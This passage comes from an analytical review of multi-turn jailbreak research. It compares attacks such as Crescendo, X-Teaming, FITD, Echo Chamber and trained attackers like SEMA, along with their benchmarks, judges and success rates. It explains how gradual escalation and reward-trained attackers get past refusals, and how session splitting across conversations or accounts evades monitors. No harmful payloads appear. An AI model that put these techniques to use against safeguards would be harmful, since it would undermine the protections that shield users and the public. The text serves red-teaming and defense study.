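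X-Teaming worked as well after the repair as before, so under a literal reading of the test adopted earlier, it would count as having found a new weakness. But the repair may have been too narrow. A model trained on one style of escalating conversation could learn to recognise that style, and X-Teaming would then get past it by using the same gradual approach with different characters and settings. Rahman and colleagues used X-Teaming to build a broader training set of 30,000 conversations. Models trained on part of it resisted multi-turn attacks 28.3% better than models trained on ActorAttack's data, so at least some of the gap came from the narrowness of the earlier training.

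### Attackers that learn from rewards

The attacker models in GOAT, Tempest and X-Teaming were general-purpose models following written instructions. Other researchers trained the attacker, as Perez and colleagues had done for single questions in 2022. *SEMA* (2026) describes an attacker that learned without examples of existing attacks. It was first trained on multi-turn attacks it had written, so that it would produce usable conversations. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it based on the target's final reply.

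Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoFiBreak*, reused the main part of that reward and wrote it as

R = a × (c + d) / 2

where a measures how closely the reply addresses the original goal, c how far the target complied with something harmful, and d how detailed the reply is. Each runs from 0 to 1. A reply that names the forger in one short sentence might score a = 1, c = 1 and d = 0.2, for a reward of 0.6. A full account of how a different novel ends would score nothing, because a would be 0. Without that factor, an attacker could earn rewards by drifting to an easier subject, as some of the attacker models of 2023 had done.

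SEMA's attacker writes all its messages before the target answers any of them. Like the Contextual Interaction Attack, it can't adapt to the replies as Crescendo does, yet *SEMA* reports an average success rate of 80.1% on three target models with one attempt per request. Training seems to have partly replaced this adaptation, since the attacker learned beforehand which kinds of question tended to work.

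The measured success rate again depends heavily on the judge. On one small target model, it ranged across judges from 77.5% to 99.2% for SEMA and from 8.8% to 99.2% for ActorAttack.

### Which turn deserves the credit

An attacker that receives its reward at the end of a conversation can't tell which message earned it. In SEMA's method of training, the attacker writes a group of conversations for the same request, and each conversation's reward counts relative to the group:

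A_i = (r_i - average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Every message in conversation i then gets the same credit, A_i. If a reader of the novel learns the ending after four questions, a pointless question about the author's childhood gets as much credit as the question about motives.

*Not All Turns Matter*, which the previous section mentioned for its use of ActorAttack, is mainly about this problem. It removed one earlier turn at a time from finished conversations and had the target answer the same final message again. Removing a turn from a successful attack made it fail 47.1% of the time and made no difference the rest of the time. Removing a turn from a failed attack made it succeed 5.9% of the time, so an early question can sometimes spoil an attack.

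These percentages are only rough measures of what each turn contributed. Chat models reply partly at random, so a new reply can be a refusal even if the removed turn was irrelevant. The test can also miss turns that mattered. If two questions both established that the sister needed money, the attack might still work with either one removed but fail with both removed, and the test would count each as redundant.

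In *Not All Turns Matter*, the attacker gets more credit for the turns whose removal weakened the attack most. *MJ*, another 2026 paper on training attackers, instead has a judge score every reply. Each message gets credit for the reply it produced and for later replies, compared with other conversations at the same stage. A question about the characters' motives might earn little at first but still get credit if the conversation went well afterwards. Two ways of weighting immediate and later progress reached average success rates of about 98%, compared with 87% for SEMA. *MJ* concludes that giving each turn separate credit mattered more than the exact weighting.

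In *Not All Turns Matter*, the trained attacker's successful conversations usually began with messages that a safety classifier rated as safe and became more harmful later. Failed ones often revealed the goal too early or stayed harmless for too long. The best timing depended on the target. Attacks on Qwen2.5-7B could recover from an early refusal, but attacks on gpt-oss-20b rarely did. These results are better evidence about when to escalate than anything available in 2024, but a hobbyist had already described the same pattern in January 2023.

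### What automation improves

These programs would make testing easier even if they all exploited the same old weakness. The human red teamers at Scale AI needed more than 12 minutes on average for a successful attack. Song and colleagues report that attackers such as Crescendo, which call a large commercial model repeatedly, take 2.6 to 3.6 seconds to write an attack, while small trained models running on the researchers' own machines took 0.03 to 0.21 seconds. The programs' times cover only writing an attack, which may not succeed. But a developer can run a program like this on each new version of a chatbot and compare the results, which would be very expensive with people.

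Trained attackers can also repeat themselves, as the one Perez and colleagues trained in 2022 did. A developer could then run thousands of attacks and learn about only one trick. Song and colleagues therefore rewarded their attacker for variety, but only when an attack was reasonably effective.

The variety of attacks was hard to measure because a common score for similarity in meaning mostly reflected the subject of the request. Attacks on the same request with different strategies averaged 0.65, while attacks on different requests with the same strategy averaged 0.35. The researchers removed the subject from the comparison before calculating the reward, and their attacker then found 1.6 to 2 times as many successful strategies as the strongest earlier attackers.

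The extra variety showed where particular models were weak. GPT-5-mini was most vulnerable to fictional settings, and Claude Opus 4.6 to requests for step-by-step instructions or specific details. Song and colleagues had trained the attacker only against Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, but it succeeded on 71% of requests to Claude Opus 4.6 when given ten tries at each. This suggests that models from different companies share weaknesses.

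### Two attacks with familiar parts

In February 2025, Weng, Jin and colleagues published *Foot-In-The-Door*, which describes an attack called FITD. Wang and colleagues had published an attack with the same name a year earlier. Both attacks are based on the same 1966 psychology experiment.

In the 2025 version, a model writes a series of requests that rise from harmless to harmful. If the target refuses a request, the program deletes that request from the conversation, then either inserts one of intermediate strength or tells the target that its previous answer did not fit the question and asks for a better one. The attack succeeded on an average of 94% of requests across seven models, with three attempts per request.

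Weng and colleagues say their main novelties are building on the target's own replies and two ways of handling a refusal. Crescendo had already built on the target's replies, and Wang and colleagues had already replaced refused requests with smaller ones. Asking the target to correct an earlier answer is less familiar, although hobbyists and Crescendo's researchers had also asked chatbots to revise their own text.

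Weng and colleagues object that Crescendo and ActorAttack rely on handwritten prompts and succeed less often. These are reasons to prefer a different search procedure, but they don't point to a different weakness. The researchers evidently knew the idea was not new, since their paper has an appendix comparing FITD with other foot-in-the-door attacks.

Echo Chamber is a clearer case. NeuralTrust, an AI security company, announced the attack in June 2025. *The Echo Chamber Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreak*, a later paper by the company's researchers (Alobaid, Jordà Roca and colleagues, 2026), describes it as a new attack that uses gradual escalation. The attacker starts with text that only hints at the goal, asks for several continuations and picks the one closest to the goal. The attacker then keeps asking the chatbot to expand on parts of its reply. A reader of the detective novel might ask for several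 blurbs, pick one that mentions the sister and ask for more about her.

Alobaid and colleagues compare Echo Chamber's opening steps to FITD and its choice between continuations to Chain of Attack. Like Crescendo, Echo Chamber expands on the chatbot's own words. Alobaid and colleagues say that it differs from attacks that rely on aggressive backtracking, but they used backtracking in most of their manual tests. They suggest finishing the attack with Crescendo or a similar method when it gets stuck.

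Their table of earlier attacks lists Crescendo under 2025, after FITD. They say they sorted the table by the date of each first preprint, but Crescendo's first version appeared in April 2024.

On 12 harmful tasks, the automated version of Echo Chamber succeeded 45.0% of the time across seven models, compared with 28.6% for Crescendo. Even if that lead holds up, it would show a better search, not a new weakness. According to the paper's section on defences, the same measures would also help against Crescendo, Chain of Attack and FITD, which also suggests that the weakness is not new. Echo Chamber added evidence on newer models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and some variation in the search, but was otherwise mostly a new name for the same kind of attack.

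### Forty-five methods and four labels

For their 2026 review, Li and colleagues searched the literature up to 10 August 2026 and found 60 separate records. They dropped four and sorted the rest into 45 attack methods and 11 surveys, benchmarks and similar works. They excluded single messages with invented dialogues, as well as attacks that prepare everything beforehand and then send only one request.

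They labelled each method according to how the attacker organises a harmful goal. A method can have several labels. Counting the labels in their full list gives these totals:

| Label | What the attacker organises | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue escalation | Messages in a conversation, so that earlier ones prepare for later ones | 40 |
| Strategy refinement | The plan of attack | 32 |
| Trajectory branching | Several related conversations that guide one another | 8 |
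| Session splitting | Parts of the goal, spread over separate conversations | 3 |

The 45 methods have 83 labels between them. Crescendo, GOAT, X-Teaming and SEMA count as both escalation and refinement, while Tempest counts as refinement and branching. Two reviewers labeled the methods independently, agreed on 40 of the 45, and settled the others by discussion. The refinement label also covers attacks that follow a fixed schedule and never revise anything.

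The list is also incomplete, leaving out Wang and colleagues' foot-in-the-door attack, Red Queen, and the attackers from *Not All Turns Matter* and *MJ*. Some of these may have failed the inclusion rules, but 45 is best treated as a rough count of published methods.

"Escalation" could name a weakness in the target, because it describes the messages the target receives, whereas "refinement" names a kind of search the attacker uses to choose those messages, which the target has no access to.

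Branching is also a way of searching. Li and colleagues argue that a defender may need to compare related conversations to notice the search, since each branch can look ordinary on its own. This would help catch someone running Tempest. But the successful branch still contains a complete path to the forbidden answer, so a monitor that checked that whole branch could in principle block it without access to the others.

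A better search still raises the success rate. Li and colleagues ran three versions of X-Teaming with the same turn limit and number of retries. The first followed a single fixed plan, the second chose between plans using the verifier's scores, and the third had a model choose after reading the whole history. Their success rates on GPT-4o were 54%, 64% and 82%, respectively, and the order was the same on three other targets. The second and third versions also had a pool of plans to draw on, so better choices may not explain the entire gain.

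### A task in pieces

Session splitting most plausibly exploits a different weakness. The attacker divides a goal into parts, asks for each in a separate conversation and combines the answers elsewhere. Li and colleagues describe one method that splits a program into separate functions and later joins the code. Another uses different models to divide the task, answer the parts and combine the results. The third targets AI systems that use software tools, and passes the pieces along in stored files.

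A monitor that checks each conversation separately could miss a session-splitting attack even if it made no mistakes, because no single conversation reveals the attacker's aim. Training a model to refuse escalating conversations would not help either. Session splitting needs a different defence, one that links conversations, so it meets the test for a new weakness.

Zhou and colleagues had already split requests into pieces, but they asked for all the pieces in a single conversation. Moving the pieces into separate conversations removes evidence that a monitor of one conversation could have used.

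The weakness is less clearly the model's. If every piece is harmless, the model has given no answer that it should have refused, and the attack may not be a jailbreak in the usual sense. A librarian who answers innocent questions from three visitors has done nothing wrong. Any failure lies with the service as a whole, which could have detected that one person was collecting the pieces.

The published evidence doesn't settle how serious the problem is. Li and colleagues found no versions of these attacks suitable for their controlled experiments, so they analysed session splitting without testing it. Two of the three methods are also labelled as escalation, and their success may depend partly on the wording of the requests within each conversation. A fair test would also have to measure how much the separate answers help someone who already knows enough to divide the task and combine the results.

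Linking conversations from the same account would catch the simplest cases. An attacker could then use several accounts, or send different pieces to different companies' chatbots so that no single company would have all the conversations to compare.

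## Whether later attacks beat Crescendo on equal terms

Most later papers that tested Crescendo reported beating it, but they used different budgets, judges and attacker models. Zhang and colleagues built MT-JailBench to compare multi-turn attacks under the same conditions. They re-ran Crescendo and four later attacks: Chain of Attack, X-Teaming, the 2025 Foot-In-The-Door attack (FITD) and ActorBreaker (formerly ActorAttack). They tested all five on the same 159 HarmBench requests and used Qwen2.5-32B to write the messages for every attack.

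### Five attacks in interchangeable parts

Zhang and colleagues count the judge as one of an attack's five parts. The others are the strategy (the overall plan), message generation, refinement (rewriting messages that fail) and flow control (deciding whether to continue, retry, restart or stop).

In the detective novel example, a reader's strategy could be to discuss the family, then the house, then the will, and message generation would word each question. If the chatbot refused to discuss the will, flow control would determine whether to ask again, and refinement would reword the question.

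| Attack | Judge | Strategy | When it writes messages | Refinement | What guides flow control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | Five-point score | Fixed | During the conversation | Rewrites in light of the reply | Refusals |
| Chain of Attack | Yes or no | Fixed | In advance | Rewrites in light of the reply | Similarity to the goal |
| FITD | Yes or no | Fixed | In advance | Inserts an intermediate request | Refusals |
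| ActorBreaker | Five-point score | Made for each request | In advance | Rewrites in light of the reply | Refusals |
| X-Teaming | Five-point score | Made for each request | During the conversation | Rewrites using a model's written criticism | The judge's score |

Every entry in Crescendo's row also appears in the row of at least one later attack. ActorBreaker has no unique entry either, so at this level of detail it is a new combination of familiar parts. The categories are broad, though, so two "fixed" strategies can be quite different. Zhang and colleagues also gave Crescendo the five-point judge, which makes it look a little more like X-Teaming and ActorBreaker than the original did. All five parts belong to the attacker, so the table shows how similar the attacks are as search procedures, not whether they exploit the same weakness.

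### The budget and the judge on GPT-4o

Zhang and colleagues first ran each attack with roughly its published settings, its own judge and up to 50 messages to the target. They then limited every attack to ten messages, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts. Both setups allowed up to five turns per conversation. Separately, they checked the successes with three judges, adapted from the papers on the later attacks, and counted only those that all three accepted. The table gives the success rates on GPT-4o.

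| Attack | Own budget, own judge | Limited budget, own judge | Own budget, three judges | Limited budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| FITD | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |

Crescendo ranked fourth when each attack used its own budget and judge, but first under equal conditions. The later attacks fell behind it for different reasons.

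X-Teaming started 13.7 percentage points ahead of Crescendo but lost its lead because of the smaller budget. Stricter judging alone reduced the lead to 7.8 points, whereas the smaller budget alone put X-Teaming 7.6 points behind. Chain of Attack lost its lead because of the judges. It was still slightly ahead of Crescendo with ten messages and its own judge, but with three judges it was 15.7 points behind even with 50 messages. The judges also caused almost all of FITD's fall. ActorBreaker was never ahead, and the smaller budget cut its success rate by more than half.

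Crescendo did slightly better with fewer messages, by eight requests out of 159. Extra messages should not have hurt it, so this is probably chance, and it gives some idea of how much a result can vary from one run to the next. Crescendo's final lead over X-Teaming is only 12 requests. If the two results came from independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.673 × 0.327 / 159 + 0.598 × 0.402 / 159) ≈ 5.4 percentage points

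A gap of 7.5 points could then easily be due to chance. The true uncertainty may be smaller because both attacks were tested on the same requests, but the order of the top two is still uncertain. Crescendo's lead of more than 22 points over the other three attacks is much too large to attribute to chance.

### Whether ten messages is a fair limit

The limited budget kept X-Teaming and ActorBreaker from changing plans, which both rely on. Each had only one plan or starting point, and the attack ended if it failed, even if there were messages left. The budget therefore capped the number of messages but didn't make every attack use the same number.

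The larger budget was also uneven, this time against Crescendo. Zhang and colleagues allowed X-Teaming ten plans and ActorBreaker five starting points, but gave Crescendo only extra retries within a conversation, even though Crescendo's original tool ran ten separate conversations for each task. X-Teaming beat Crescendo on all four target models when it had 50 messages and three judges checked the results, but it also had fresh starts that Crescendo lacked.

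In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues combined each method's message generation with X-Teaming's refinement and flow control, then ran the attacks from scratch up to 15 times, skipping requests that had already succeeded. X-Teaming used a different prepared plan each time. Crescendo kept the same general strategy, so its runs varied only through the attacker model's wording, which was set to be fairly random.

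Crescendo reached a high success rate within the first few runs. X-Teaming improved more slowly but reached about the same rate. The original X-Teaming and ActorAttack papers lacked a comparison like this. These results suggest that random variation within one good strategy can be as effective as a pool of named strategies.

The researchers also measured how similar in meaning the messages from different runs were. On GPT-4o, similarity between opening messages averaged 0.81 for Crescendo and 0.77 for X-Teaming, so X-Teaming's plans produced somewhat more varied openings. Over all turns, the averages were 0.82 and 0.81, so conversations that started from different plans apparently converged as they approached the same goal. But Song and colleagues found that this kind of score mostly reflects the subject of a request, so it may miss differences in approach.

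### Three judges, one model

Requiring three judges to agree is less strict than it sounds, because all three were GPT-4o with different instructions and may make the same mistakes. GPT-4o was also one of the targets.

The instructions still made a large difference. The judge adapted from Chain of Attack accepted fewer than half as many of FITD's successes as the judge adapted from FITD did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a judge written for one attack can fit that attack too closely and inflate its success rate.

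The choice of judge also affects what an attack does. In MT-JailBench, each attack uses its own judge to decide when it has succeeded and can stop. FITD's judge is lenient, so FITD could stop at a weak reply with most of its messages unused, and then fail the check by the other two judges. This would explain why its success rate on GPT-4o was 17.6% with either budget. With a stricter judge of its own, FITD might have continued and got a better answer. The final ranking therefore partly compares the attacks' own judges, and it may underrate FITD and Chain of Attack.

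### Other targets and a recombined attack

On GPT-5, Crescendo initially had the lowest figure of the five attacks, 24.1%, compared with a reported 81.1% for Chain of Attack. With ten messages and three judges, X-Teaming led with 25.2%, followed by Crescendo with 18.3% and Chain of Attack with 11.3%. Crescendo led on the other two targets, but beat X-Teaming by only 4.4 points on Llama 3 70B and 6.9 points on Llama 3 8B.

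To find out which parts of Crescendo mattered most, Zhang and colleagues replaced one part at a time with its counterpart from another attack. Replacing the message generation lowered the success rate substantially, while replacing refinement or flow control had smaller effects. They suggest that Crescendo and X-Teaming did well because both write each message after reading the target's last reply.

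That fits the earlier evidence that Crescendo's main contribution was adapting its questions. But the researchers had to simplify some parts to make them fit together. For example, they removed Chain of Attack's ability to go back a turn and kept only one of FITD's two ways of handling a refusal. A part that did badly in this test might do better in its original attack.

They then built CrescendoX, which combines Crescendo's message generation with X-Teaming's refinement and flow control. Each attack could send up to 20 messages, with no restarts, and only the five-point judge decided whether it had succeeded. CrescendoX beat both Crescendo and X-Teaming on 19 of 21 target models. On Llama 4 Scout, it succeeded on 89.9% of requests, compared with 64.8% for Crescendo and 59.8% for X-Teaming.

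X-Teaming's methods for revising messages and managing retries usually made Crescendo stronger, so the later research was useful. The two exceptions were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on which plain Crescendo did best, with 30.8% and 21.4%, compared with 3.1% and 0.6% for X-Teaming. Crescendo beat X-Teaming on 13 of the 21 models.

### Other comparisons from 2026

Three other papers tested Crescendo and X-Teaming on the same 159 HarmBench requests, with one attempt at each. They are *SEMA*, *Not All Turns Matter* and *SEMA-Auto*, a follow-up to *SEMA* by Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026). *SEMA-Auto* shares an author with Crescendo. For the figures below, all three papers used HarmBench's own classifier as the judge. Each figure is an average over a group of target models.

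| Comparison | Target models | Crescendo | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, limited budget and three judges | Four | 48.8% | 45.8% |
| *SEMA* | Three | 40.9% | 37.3% |
| *Not All Turns Matter* | Three | 32.5% | 40.5% |
| Feng and colleagues, ordinary models | Five | 42.8% | 52.2% |
| Feng and colleagues, models with stronger safety training | Four | 18.7% | 7.1% |

Neither Crescendo nor X-Teaming wins consistently, and different target models are only part of the reason. *SEMA* and *Not All Turns Matter* both tested gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, with the same requests and judge. Crescendo beat X-Teaming by 35.2% to 18.9% in *SEMA* but lost by 10.7% to 36.5% in *Not All Turns Matter*.

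The remaining differences are in how the researchers ran the attacks. *Not All Turns Matter* limited Crescendo to five turns and one backtrack, a serious handicap against a model that refuses often. *SEMA* generated both attacks' messages in conversations with other models, then sent those messages to gpt-oss-20b, so neither attack could adapt to its replies. This may have hurt X-Teaming more. On Llama 3.1 8B, X-Teaming's success rate was 22.0% in *SEMA* and 50.3% in the follow-up, where Feng and colleagues describe it as reading the target's replies. Crescendo's rose less, from 34.0% to 48.4%.

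The two studies do agree on Claude Haiku 4.5, where both found Crescendo clearly ahead of X-Teaming. Feng and colleagues recorded no successes for X-Teaming on that model, and Zhang and colleagues recorded a success rate of 0.6%. Feng and colleagues also found Crescendo ahead on GPT-5.4 and far ahead on gpt-oss-120b. On GPT-6 Astra, the newest model they tested, X-Teaming led by 6.3% to 3.8%, a difference of four requests.

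The older attacks' rankings also depended on which replies the judge read. Feng and colleagues normally judged only the last reply, and GOAT's success rate then averaged 17.6% on the five ordinary models, far behind Crescendo and X-Teaming. When they counted a success at any of the first ten turns, GOAT rose to 63.0% and overtook both. Apparently, GOAT had often obtained a harmful answer but continued the conversation until the last reply was harmless.

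A judge that checks only for refusals can distort the ranking even more. By that measure, ActorAttack had the highest success rate of any attack in *SEMA* on gpt-oss-20b, at 91.7% of HarmBench requests. Its success rate fell to 3.2% when a language model judged whether the replies met the original goal, because its questions had drifted towards harmless subjects.

### A weaker Crescendo and a familiar idea

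Outside MT-JailBench, *Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026) matched message limits across attacks most carefully. It gave every attack at most 20 messages per run, including those the attack later deleted, and used the same judge throughout. With the larger of the paper's two attacker models, Crescendo succeeded on 4.4% of 90 HarmBench requests to GPT-4o in a single run, far below the 67.3% it achieved in MT-JailBench with half as many messages.

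The two studies used different attacker models, judges and selections of requests, and Novikova and colleagues cut off the target's replies at 512 tokens, or several hundred words. They also changed Crescendo itself, writing new instructions for its attacker model with help from a GPT model. Their printed version contains no examples of successful conversations, while Crescendo's researchers and Zhang and colleagues both supplied them.

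Novikova and colleagues also misdescribe how Crescendo handles refusals. They write that its attacker model receives the same shortened history as the target and so keeps no information about deleted questions. In the published design, the attacker has a separate history that includes the deleted questions.

This matters because the main idea of their own attack, R³, is that the attacker should remember refused questions after deleting them from the target's history. Across two of their tests, R³ succeeded at least once in five runs on an average of 51.1% of tasks. The rate fell to 36.1% when they also deleted the questions from the attacker's memory. If they ran Crescendo as they described it, they compared R³ with a version that lacked this memory, which their own results show to be valuable.

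R³ adds a written reason for each failure and replaces the full conversation with a short summary. The researchers also provided new evidence by measuring how much the memory helps. The principle that attacker and target should remember different things was already part of Crescendo in 2024, so R³ rediscovered it.

The choice of requests may also have affected the attacks' rankings. On 15 tasks taken from the Crescendo paper, Crescendo led on GPT-4o with 20.0% in a single run, followed by GOAT with 13.3% and ActorAttack with 6.7%. On the HarmBench requests, GOAT led with 10.0%, ActorAttack had 7.8% and Crescendo came last. Each of these percentages represents between one and nine successes, so chance could explain the reversal. Still, tasks chosen by an attack's inventors are a poor basis for comparing it with rivals. The comparisons that used the 159 HarmBench requests avoid that problem,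 but any peculiarity of that set could affect all of them.

### Attackers with thousands of practice conversations

Attackers trained with rewards have the clearest advantage over Crescendo. *SEMA* reports 75.0% for its attacker and 40.9% for Crescendo. The newer attacker by Feng and colleagues, which uses the target's replies and controls when to stop, averaged 82.2% on the five ordinary models, compared with 42.8% for Crescendo. The researchers trained it against only one of the five, so it had not simply learned each target's weak points.

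Giving each attack the same number of messages in the test doesn't account for training, however. With the default settings in *Not All Turns Matter*, an attacker trains for 130 rounds, each with four requests and eight conversations per request, for a total of 4,160 conversations before the test begins. That much training is reasonable for a developer who will run the attacker many times, but it would make little sense for someone who wants the answer to a single request.

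Training against one weak model was also not enough for the four models with stronger safety training, so Feng and colleagues had to train a separate attacker against each. Their method then had an average success rate of 59.6%, compared with 18.7% for Crescendo. The attacker from *Not All Turns Matter*, trained against GPT-6 Astra in the same way, succeeded on only 3.8% of requests, the same rate as untrained Crescendo.

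### A ranking is not a list of weaknesses

MT-JailBench's success rates cannot establish that the attacks Crescendo beat contain nothing new, because an attack with a lower success rate may still succeed on requests where Crescendo fails. On GPT-4o, under equal conditions, Crescendo failed on 52 requests and ActorBreaker succeeded on 31. Anywhere from none to all of those 31 could be among the 52. To find out, researchers would need to compare the results request by request, with enough runs of each attack to rule out luck.

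A higher success rate doesn't show that an attack exploits a new weakness either. CrescendoX consists entirely of parts taken from two other attacks, yet it beat both on most models. Rahman and colleagues' repair experiment is more informative than any of these rankings, because it tested whether fixing a model's vulnerability to one attack also protected it against another.

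## Whether the conversation matters or only the number of tries

Ranking multi-turn attacks against each other does not show whether any of them needs a conversation. An attack that sends ten messages might succeed because the messages build on each other, or only because it gets ten tries instead of one.

There are three main explanations for why escalation works. One is that the earlier turns change how the chatbot reads the last request. After a discussion of betrayal in the detective novel, asking which character's story best shows betrayal looks like literary criticism. The second is that any long conversation weakens refusal, perhaps because the publisher's instruction is by then far back in the text. If so, three turns about gardening would help the reader as much as three about the characters. The third is that each message is another chance for the chatbot to reveal the ending, in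 which case the reader could ask for it outright and keep trying.

All three explanations could be partly true, in different proportions for different models. Most papers on multi-turn attacks can't separate them, because an escalating conversation has more relevant context, more text and more messages than a direct request.

### Asking again or building up

For their 2026 review, Li and colleagues tried to separate the effects of escalation and persistence. They attacked four models with the same 100 harmful requests in three ways. The first method sent each request once. The second repeated it up to ten times, with an attacker model slightly rewording it after each refusal. The third used FITD, the 2025 foot-in-the-door attack, with a limit of ten turns. GPT-4o judged all the replies.

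The last column of the table gives the most that ten independent tries in fresh chats could achieve, as explained below. This column is not from the review.

| Target model | One direct request | Repeated rewording | Escalation | Upper limit for ten fresh chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% | over 99% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% | 72% |
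| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% | 40% |

Repetition added only 2 to 6 percentage points to the success rate of a direct request, while escalation added 39 to 62. Li and colleagues concluded that an attack's success depends on how the attacker organises the requests, not only on the amount of conversation.

The experiment shows that repeating a request to a chatbot within one conversation works badly, but it is weaker evidence that extra tries don't matter. The repeated requests seem to have stayed in a single conversation, since Li and colleagues describe it as about as long as the escalating one. Each new try therefore followed a series of refusals, and a model that continues text plausibly is likely to refuse again. FITD deletes refused requests from the conversation, so the experiment partly compared a history full of refusals with one that had none.

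Even with the same number of turns, the two conversations may also have contained different amounts of text, because a refusal is often only a sentence or two, while the answer to a harmless question can run to several paragraphs.

A fairer way to test the number of tries would be to send the request in ten fresh chats. If each try has a probability p of working, the formula 1-(1-p)^k gives an upper limit on how often at least one of k tries would work. For GPT-4o, with p at 12% and k at 10, the limit is 72%, almost exactly escalation's success rate. Escalation's success rate was also within four percentage points of the limit on Llama-3 and Llama-3.3-70B.

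The result from fresh chats would probably be well below the limit because some requests are much harder than others, so the experiment doesn't show where between 12% and 72% it would be.

*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 10,389 prepared multi-turn attacks, provides some evidence on how much fresh chats help. The researchers ran their own attacks and four older collections up to ten times each. On Llama 3.1 8B, the conversations by Scale AI's human red teamers succeeded 49% of the time with one try and 78% with ten. The success rate of Red Queen's cover stories rose from 7% to 34%, compared with a limit of 52%. Llama Guard judged these attempts, and it agreed with people on 93% of a sample of Llama 3.1 8B's replies.

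Those tries repeated whole conversations, so they can't show how often a direct request would have succeeded. But they suggest that starting fresh works much better than rewording the request again after a refusal. Chouldechova and colleagues also gave each request many independent tries when they tested plain repetition on Llama 2, and their results suggest the same.

### Comparisons that give one side more messages

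One of the largest reported gains from extra turns is in *AutoAdv* (Reddy, Zagula and Saban, 2025). Its attacker model disguises a harmful request, sends it, and rewrites it if the target refuses. On Llama 3.1 8B, it succeeded on 35% of requests with one message and 86% with up to five. The paper concludes that long exchanges appear to erode a model's defences.

The numbers can be explained without any erosion. Five independent tries, each with a 35% chance of success, would succeed at least once in up to about 88% of cases. Fresh chats might do worse than that, and AutoAdv's later messages were not independent of the earlier ones. Still, comparing one message with up to five cannot show that the conversation itself raised the success rate. AutoAdv is also only loosely an escalation attack, because its first message already contains the disguised request.

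In November 2025 Reddy and colleagues revised their paper and the attack, and reported a 95% success rate on Llama 3.1 8B within six turns, a gain of 24% over a single message. If they meant percentage points, the first message alone succeeded about 71% of the time, twice as often as in July. The test requests had changed, so the two versions are not strictly comparable, but the benefit of extra turns evidently depends on how good the first message is. Removing the handwritten examples that the attacker model learned from lowered the six-turn success rate from 95% to 78%, a drop not much smaller than the reported gain from the extra turns.

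Reddy and colleagues also found that each additional turn helped less than the one before. Extra tries alone would also produce that pattern, because the easy requests succeed early and the hard ones remain.

The comparison in *MultiBreak* seems better matched. It tested single messages and conversations of two to six turns on the same harmful goals, with one try each. The conversations succeeded more often, and the gap grew with the number of turns. In one category of harm, six-turn conversations did 44.8% better than single messages.

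One try at a six-turn conversation still sends six messages. The comparison also has a selection problem. The *MultiBreak* researchers built their collection by keeping conversations that had worked against several models and discarding most of the rest, then compared these with new single messages written by a different program. They also chose the five categories for their closer analysis because single messages had done worst there. Some of those low scores were probably bad luck, so almost any second method would look like an improvement.

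### The order of the questions

Li and colleagues' second experiment is more informative about the length of a conversation, because it kept the number of turns the same. It used an attack called MRCJ, which asks a series of preliminary questions, each labeled by how harmful it is, before the harmful request. In one version the questions became steadily more harmful, in another all were mild, and in a third they covered the same range of harm as the first but in a jumbled order. The researchers tried 50 final requests on each of seven models.

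| Target model | Rising order | Mild questions throughout | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7b | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna-13b | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama-3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |

On Llama-3, the order itself seems to have mattered. Rising order beat both alternatives by at least 34 percentage points, or 17 requests, which is too much to put down to chance. The number of turns can't explain the gap, and neither can the presence of harsher questions, because the random version contained them too.

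On the two Vicuna models, mild questions worked as well as rising ones, so escalating didn't help, but random order did far worse. A harsh question near the start may have drawn a refusal that stayed in the conversation and made later refusals more likely. On Gemma, random order succeeded on only three fewer requests than rising order, while mild questions succeeded on 12 fewer, so the harsher questions seem to have mattered more than their order.

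Li and colleagues write that rising order had the largest advantage on models with robust safety training, such as ChatGLM and Llama-3. That is true of Llama-3, but on ChatGLM rising order beat mild questions by only four requests out of 50. Averaged over all seven models, the success rates were 89% for rising order, 77% for mild questions alone and 60% for harsh and mild questions in random order.

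A follow-up experiment gives some idea of how stable these figures are. It used the same models and final requests to compare seven schedules that reached the same level of harm in four steps without ever lowering it. The evenly rising schedule succeeded on 68% of requests to Llama-3 and 96% of those to ChatGLM, compared with 82% and 74% for rising order in the first experiment. These differences between similar set-ups are larger than several of the gaps in the table.

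The choice of schedule mattered even more. Across schedules, the final success rate ranged from 20% to 96% on Llama-3 and from 10% to 100% on Qwen2. Some of this variation depended on which round was scored. One schedule had succeeded on 90% of requests to Qwen2 by the second round but on only 10% in the fourth. GOAT, similarly, often obtained a harmful answer but then got harmless replies in later turns. The evenly rising schedule had the highest average final success rate, 90%, but was not the best on every model.

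Neither experiment included an unrelated conversation of the same length, which would most directly test whether length alone weakens refusal. Cheng and colleagues' small test with two random questions counts against the idea that any conversation weakens refusal, but much longer conversations could still do so.

### A conversation in a single message

If escalation depends on the target taking part in a conversation, the attack should fail when someone combines the user's messages into one. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, tested this on the 537 successful conversations published by Scale AI's red-team researchers. Their method, M2S ("multi-turn to single-turn"), removes the model's replies and formats the user's messages as a bulleted list, a numbered list or computer code.

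For comparison, the researchers replayed each original conversation one message at a time. The table gives the range of success rates for the three single-message formats and the rate of success in at least one of them.

| Target model | Replayed conversation | Each single-message format | Best of the three formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2% to 85.8% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2% to 63.1% | 70.6% |
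| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8% to 88.8% | 95.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2% to 88.6% | 95.5% |

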